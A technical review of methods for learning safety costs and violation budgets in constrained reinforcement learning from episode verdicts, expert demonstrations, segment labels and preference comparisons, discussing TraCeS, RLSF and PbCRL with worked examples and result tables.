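Most methods for violation budgets require the cost of each step and the size of the budget. HazardWorld's interpreter could read the budget from a sentence, but often people can judge only the episode as a whole. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) gives the example of a car leaving its lane, which may be fine at low speed to avoid an animal but not at high speed on a clear road. A passenger can tell an acceptable drive from an unacceptable one without being able to assign a cost to each second outside the lane.

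A learning program has a set of episodes, each accepted or rejected as a whole, and has to work out which steps to discourage. Suppose a character is allowed at most three hits but takes four, and a judge rejects the episode. Removing any one of the four hits would have reversed the verdict, so the verdict gives no reason to blame one hit more than another.

### What the verdicts leave open

Suppose the judge accepts an episode exactly when its total cost C is at most the budget B. If we double every cost and the budget, the condition becomes 2C ≤ 2B, and the judge accepts the same episodes. The same is true for any other positive factor, so no number of verdicts can determine the scale of the costs. This ambiguity is harmless because rescaling doesn't change which policies are permitted, whether the limit applies to each episode or to the average.

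A more important ambiguity is that verdicts on single episodes can determine an every-episode budget but not an expected budget. Hits come in whole numbers, so budgets of 3 and 3.9 produce the same verdict on every episode. But a policy that takes three hits in half of its episodes and four in the other half averages 3.5, which meets an expected budget of 3.9 and exceeds one of 3.

The verdicts don't even show that every hit counts the same. Counting 1 for every hit with a budget of 3 gives the same verdicts as counting 0 for each of the first three hits and 1 for the fourth with a budget of 0. Castellano and colleagues used this equivalence to turn a damage budget into a ban.

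### Inferring the limit from an expert

Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, use an expert's behaviour instead of verdicts. They assume the expert earns as much reward as an unknown limit allows, and look for costs that explain why the expert didn't earn more. The method requires the reward function, because without it there would be no way to determine whether the expert avoids an action because of the limit or because the action earns little reward. The limit is an expected budget, such as an average of at most 3 units of energy per episode. Because the scale of the costs is arbitrary, Gaurav and colleagues fix the budget in advance and learn only the costs.

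Their method alternates between two operations:

1. Find the policy with the highest reward under the current costs and add it to a collection.
2. Change the costs so that the cheapest policy in the collection becomes as expensive as possible, while the expert's average cost stays within the budget.

Policies that differ from the expert's gradually come to exceed the budget. Gaurav and colleagues prove that the procedure ends with the expert's behaviour if only one policy earns the expert's reward. Their practical version instead raises the average cost of a weighted mixture of the collected policies, because this is easier to compute. The proof does not cover this version, but it converged in their experiments.

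In the ten-step game, an expert with an expected budget of one hit takes every large prize. The program starts without costs, so its first policy takes all ten prizes. It then raises the cost of small prizes, which the expert never takes, and its next policy matches the expert. But the demonstrations don't limit how high that cost can go, so the program may in effect ban small prizes, although every prize has a true cost of one hit. If the large prizes later disappeared, the true budget would still allow one small prize per episode, while the learned costs might allow none.

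The method also needs a set of policies that includes the expert's. An expert who stops after the first hit keeps count of hits, so a program whose policies depend only on the step and the prize can't reproduce that behaviour.

### Feedback when the budget is known

*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) assumes that the designer knows the budget and that each step has a cost of 0 or 1. In its method, RLSF, an evaluator sees a whole episode split into segments and labels each one. The evaluator must label a segment unsafe if it contains even one unsafe step.

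The chance that a segment is safe is the product of the chances that its steps are safe. Over a long segment this product is close to zero, which makes training unstable. RLSF therefore gives every step the label of its segment and trains a classifier on the single steps. This never mislabels an unsafe step, but it mislabels a safe step whenever the segment also contains an unsafe one. If a safe kind of step appears in 40 safe segments and 60 unsafe ones, the classifier will label it unsafe.

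With enough feedback, these errors only raise the estimated cost, so a policy that meets the budget under the learned costs also meets it under the true ones. The overestimate also makes the policy too cautious, and Chirra and colleagues show that it is guaranteed to vanish only when each segment is a single step.

A label that means "at least one hit" is also a poor match for a budget that permits hits. If a good episode normally includes two or three of the permitted hits, the evaluator will label nearly every episode unsafe, and the classifier will learn little. Chirra and colleagues used whole-episode labels only in tasks with a budget of zero. In their four tasks with positive budgets, a script labelled each step individually, because the robot touches the small obstacles only briefly.

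With those step labels, RLSF came close to PPO-Lagrangian trained on the true costs in two of the four tasks, PointGoal and CarGoal, which both had a budget of 40. On PointGoal, RLSF earned a reward of 24.7 at an average cost of 35, compared with 26.2 at a cost of 34 for PPO-Lagrangian. On CarGoal it earned 24.3, compared with 27.4, and both methods slightly exceeded the budget. On the two pushing tasks it earned only about half as much as PPO-Lagrangian. The comparison favours PPO-Lagrangian because it uses PPO-Lagrangian's best run but RLSF's average over six runs.

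### How TraCeS scores each step

TraCeS does not need to know the costs or the budget. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (Low and Kumar, 2024) had already trained a model on labelled episodes to estimate how much each part of an episode contributes to its label. TraCeS turns such estimates into per-step costs that standard constrained learning can use.

Let Pₜ be the predicted probability that an episode is still acceptable after step t, with P₀ = 1. A recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of the episode forward from step to step, makes the prediction from everything that has happened so far. The score for step t is the factor by which the prediction changes,

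fₜ = Pₜ / Pₜ₋₁,

so the prediction for the whole episode is the product of the scores:

Pₙ = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ.

If the predictions after four steps are 1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.45, the scores are 1, 0.9, 1 and 0.5. The fourth step halved the chance that the episode is still acceptable, while the third made no difference. The network learns by adjusting the scores until their products match the judge's verdicts.

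Low and colleagues then require that at least 90% of episodes be acceptable, which is a chance constraint with δ = 0.1. With the predictions in place of the verdicts, this becomes E[Pₙ] ≥ 0.9. Standard methods need a sum over steps instead of a product, so TraCeS takes logarithms. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms:

log E[Pₙ] ≥ E[log f₁ + log f₂ + … + log fₙ].

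It is therefore enough to keep the right-hand side at or above log 0.9. If the learned cost of step t is kₜ = −log fₜ, the condition is

E[k₁ + k₂ + … + kₙ] ≤ −log 0.9 ≈ 0.105.

This is an expected budget, and the Lagrangian method can handle it. The scale is no longer arbitrary, because probabilities determine the learned costs. Low and colleagues stress that these substitute costs serve to control the agent and don't recover the true costs.

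The substitute condition can be much stricter than the original. The program caps the learned cost of a step at 7 for numerical stability. With a perfect classifier, an acceptable episode then costs 0 and an unacceptable one costs 7, so a budget of 0.105 permits only 1.5% of episodes to be unacceptable, instead of 10%. Without the cap, an unacceptable episode would have an infinite cost and the condition would permit none. Low and colleagues prove a bound on the gap that results from Jensen's inequality, but they acknowledge that it can be loose for long episodes.

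### Why the last hit takes all the blame

Suppose the limit is three hits and the classifier is perfect. Its prediction stays at 1 through the first three hits and drops to 0 at the fourth. The fourth hit therefore gets all the blame, although it is identical to the first three.

The table shows an episode of the ten-step game for an agent that takes every large prize. Large prizes appear at steps 1, 3, 5 and 7. The last column gives the probability, just before and just after each of these steps, that the episode will end with more than three hits.

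| Hit | Step | Prediction after the hit | Learned cost | Probability of exceeding the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.3% → 5.3% |
| Second | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3.8% → 15.0% |
| Third | 5 | 1 | 0 | 11.4% → 41.0% |
| Fourth | 7 | 0 | 7 | 34.4% → 100% |

A constrained learning algorithm estimates the expected future cost, shown in the last column, so it can detect the harm done by the first three hits even though the learned costs alone make them look harmless. The third hit raises the expected future cost from about 0.8 to 2.9 because the budget then allows no more hits. The agent can learn from this that it is worth avoiding a hit early in the episode to leave room for one later.

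This works only if the agent can keep count of the hits. In Low and colleagues' method, the policy and the estimate of future costs both use the network's summary of the episode, which can record this count. To an agent that saw only the step and the prize, the same action would seem to have a cost of 0 at some times and 7 at others, and the agent could learn only the average cost of a hit.

Even an agent that keeps count has no reason to stop after the fourth hit. The prediction is already 0 and can't fall further, so the learned penalty is the same for ten hits as for four. If further hits do more harm, the verdicts can't correct this, because they don't show how far an episode went over the limit.

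The trained networks behaved much like the perfect classifier. In the tests of TraCeS, the true budget was 25, and the learned costs typically peaked near the step where the true total crossed it. Low and colleagues interpret the peak as a sign that the method finds what caused the rejection, but it is better evidence that the network learned when the budget ran out. In the running tasks, each step above the speed limit costs 1, so the step that crosses the budget is no worse than the 25 violations before it. A separate check does support the claim that the network tells harmful steps from harmless ones, because it assigned below-average costs to steps with no true cost.

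### TraCeS against known costs

Low and colleagues compared TraCeS with PPO-Lagrangian trained on the true costs and budget, on 12 tasks with eight runs each. TraCeS's average cost was below 25 on all 12 tasks, while PPO-Lagrangian's exceeded 25 on five. TraCeS earned 1% to 21% less reward on 11 of the tasks. These averages don't show whether TraCeS met its goal of making 90% of episodes acceptable.

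They also tested a simpler program that separately estimates a cost for each step and a budget. It exceeded 25 on seven of the 12 tasks. Low and colleagues suspect this happened partly because many combinations of costs and budget fit the same labels.

However, in the main experiments TraCeS received far more than one verdict per episode. A script judged each selected episode every 20 steps, or every 5 in the shorter running tasks, so an episode of 1,000 steps came with about 50 verdicts. If an episode is acceptable at step 20 and unacceptable at step 40, those two verdicts place the breach between those steps. On four tasks, Low and colleagues also tried a single verdict at the end, with 5,000 labelled episodes.

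| Task | True costs known: reward / cost | Repeated verdicts: reward / cost | One verdict per episode: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,313 / 14.4 | 2,885 / 19.5 | 2,519 / 16.6 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,008 / 2.1 | 2,373 / 22.4 | 1,530 / 50.8 |
| AntRun | 684 / 25.4 | 591 / 21.4 | 518 / 26.6 |
| CarRun | 578 / 22.0 | 568 / 23.3 | 511 / 6.2 |

With only one verdict per episode, reward fell on every task and the average cost exceeded the budget on two of them. On HalfCheetah, the cost was about twice the budget and varied widely between runs. A single verdict on the whole episode can be enough to learn from, but much of TraCeS's reliability seems to come from the intermediate verdicts.

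In a small test with a human judge, TraCeS kept a simulated animal upright for 150 steps in 67% of evaluation episodes, compared with 50% for RLSF. Each method learned from 100 labelled episodes per run, over three runs. The result shows that TraCeS can work with human labels, but because the judge rejected an episode after a single fall, it doesn't show whether TraCeS can learn a budget from them.

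### Health that grows back

TraCeS assumes that an unacceptable episode can't become acceptable again. Every score is at most 1, so the prediction can never rise. A count of hits satisfies this assumption because the total never falls.

If health regenerates, an unacceptable episode can become acceptable again. Suppose a judge accepts an episode if the character has at most three wounds, and a potion heals one wound. After four hits the episode is unacceptable, but after a potion it is acceptable again. The prediction would have to rise from 0 to 1, but multiplying it by more scores between 0 and 1 can never raise it.

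The assumption causes less trouble if the fourth wound kills the character. Death is permanent, so the verdict never recovers even though health does. A character that takes three hits, drinks a potion and takes another hit is still alive, and a network that keeps track of wounds can leave its prediction at 1 throughout. In practice, though, predictions are uncertain, and if the network lowers its prediction to 0.6 after the third hit, the potion can't raise it again. The learned costs will then exaggerate the danger for the rest of the episode.

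### Learning from comparisons

People can often tell which of two episodes was safer even if they can't score either one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) combines such comparisons with labels that mark episodes as safe or unsafe. It starts from the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers one episode to another depends on the difference between the episodes' learned total costs. It fixes the budget at zero, so safe episodes should have a total cost of zero or less and unsafe ones a positive total.

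Comparisons reveal the order of the costs but little about their size. Suppose four episodes have true costs of 10, 20, 30 and 200, and the budget is 25. Learned totals of −2, −1, 1 and 2 put the episodes in the right order and on the right side of zero. These totals average 0, so a policy that produces the four episodes equally often appears to meet the budget in expectation, although its true average cost is 65. Li and colleagues argue that this underestimate is a common danger because one accident often leads to others, which gives a few episodes very high costs.

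Their remedy is a "dead zone", which pushes the learned cost of every unsafe episode above a positive number δ instead of just above zero. With δ = 1, the costs of the two unsafe episodes in the example might rise to 2 and 3. The average cost is then 0.5, so the policy no longer appears safe. During training, the program adjusts δ until the predicted share of unsafe episodes matches the share labelled unsafe.

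The table gives average reward and true cost on three navigation tasks, over five runs. PPO-BT learns its costs with the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, and PbCRL is the method with the dead zone.

| Task and budget | True costs known | PbCRL | PPO-BT | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 20 | 23.5 / 20.7 | 23.4 / 18.5 | 24.3 / 27.0 | 5.8 / 8.2 |
| Push, 35 | 4.8 / 36.2 | 3.2 / 34.9 | 4.1 / 41.9 | 1.1 / 20.1 |
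| Button, 40 | 9.0 / 38.3 | 8.7 / 37.5 | 9.0 / 50.8 | −2.0 / 4.3 |

On all three tasks, PbCRL met the average budget and PPO-BT exceeded it. RLSF earned far less reward on Goal than in Chirra and colleagues' own experiment, where it had a label for every step and a budget of 40. Li and colleagues suggest that RLSF overestimated the costs because it learned them from longer segments, the bias Chirra and colleagues predicted.

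The dead zone raises the costs of unsafe episodes, but the underlying ambiguity remains, because the share of unsafe episodes doesn't show whether a bad episode cost 30 or 200. The starting value of δ also mattered. On Goal and Push, 1 worked best, smaller values led to underestimates of the danger, and 2 made the agent too cautious. Li and colleagues could see this because they had the true costs for comparison, which a designer who needs the method wouldn't have. Li and colleagues also assume that people's judgements contain no errors.

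*Certified Safety Curation* (2026) presents a method that learns from a fixed dataset, training on comparisons of which segment is safer. It also uses labels for whether each episode in a random sample exceeded the budget, but only for calibration. The statistical test on these labels can be exact because the sample is random and the dataset is finite. The test also avoids the problem of blame, since counting the episodes over budget doesn't require knowing which step was at fault. But the paper defines a policy as safe when its expected cost is within the budget, and a count of breaches can't establish this because it doesn't measure their size.
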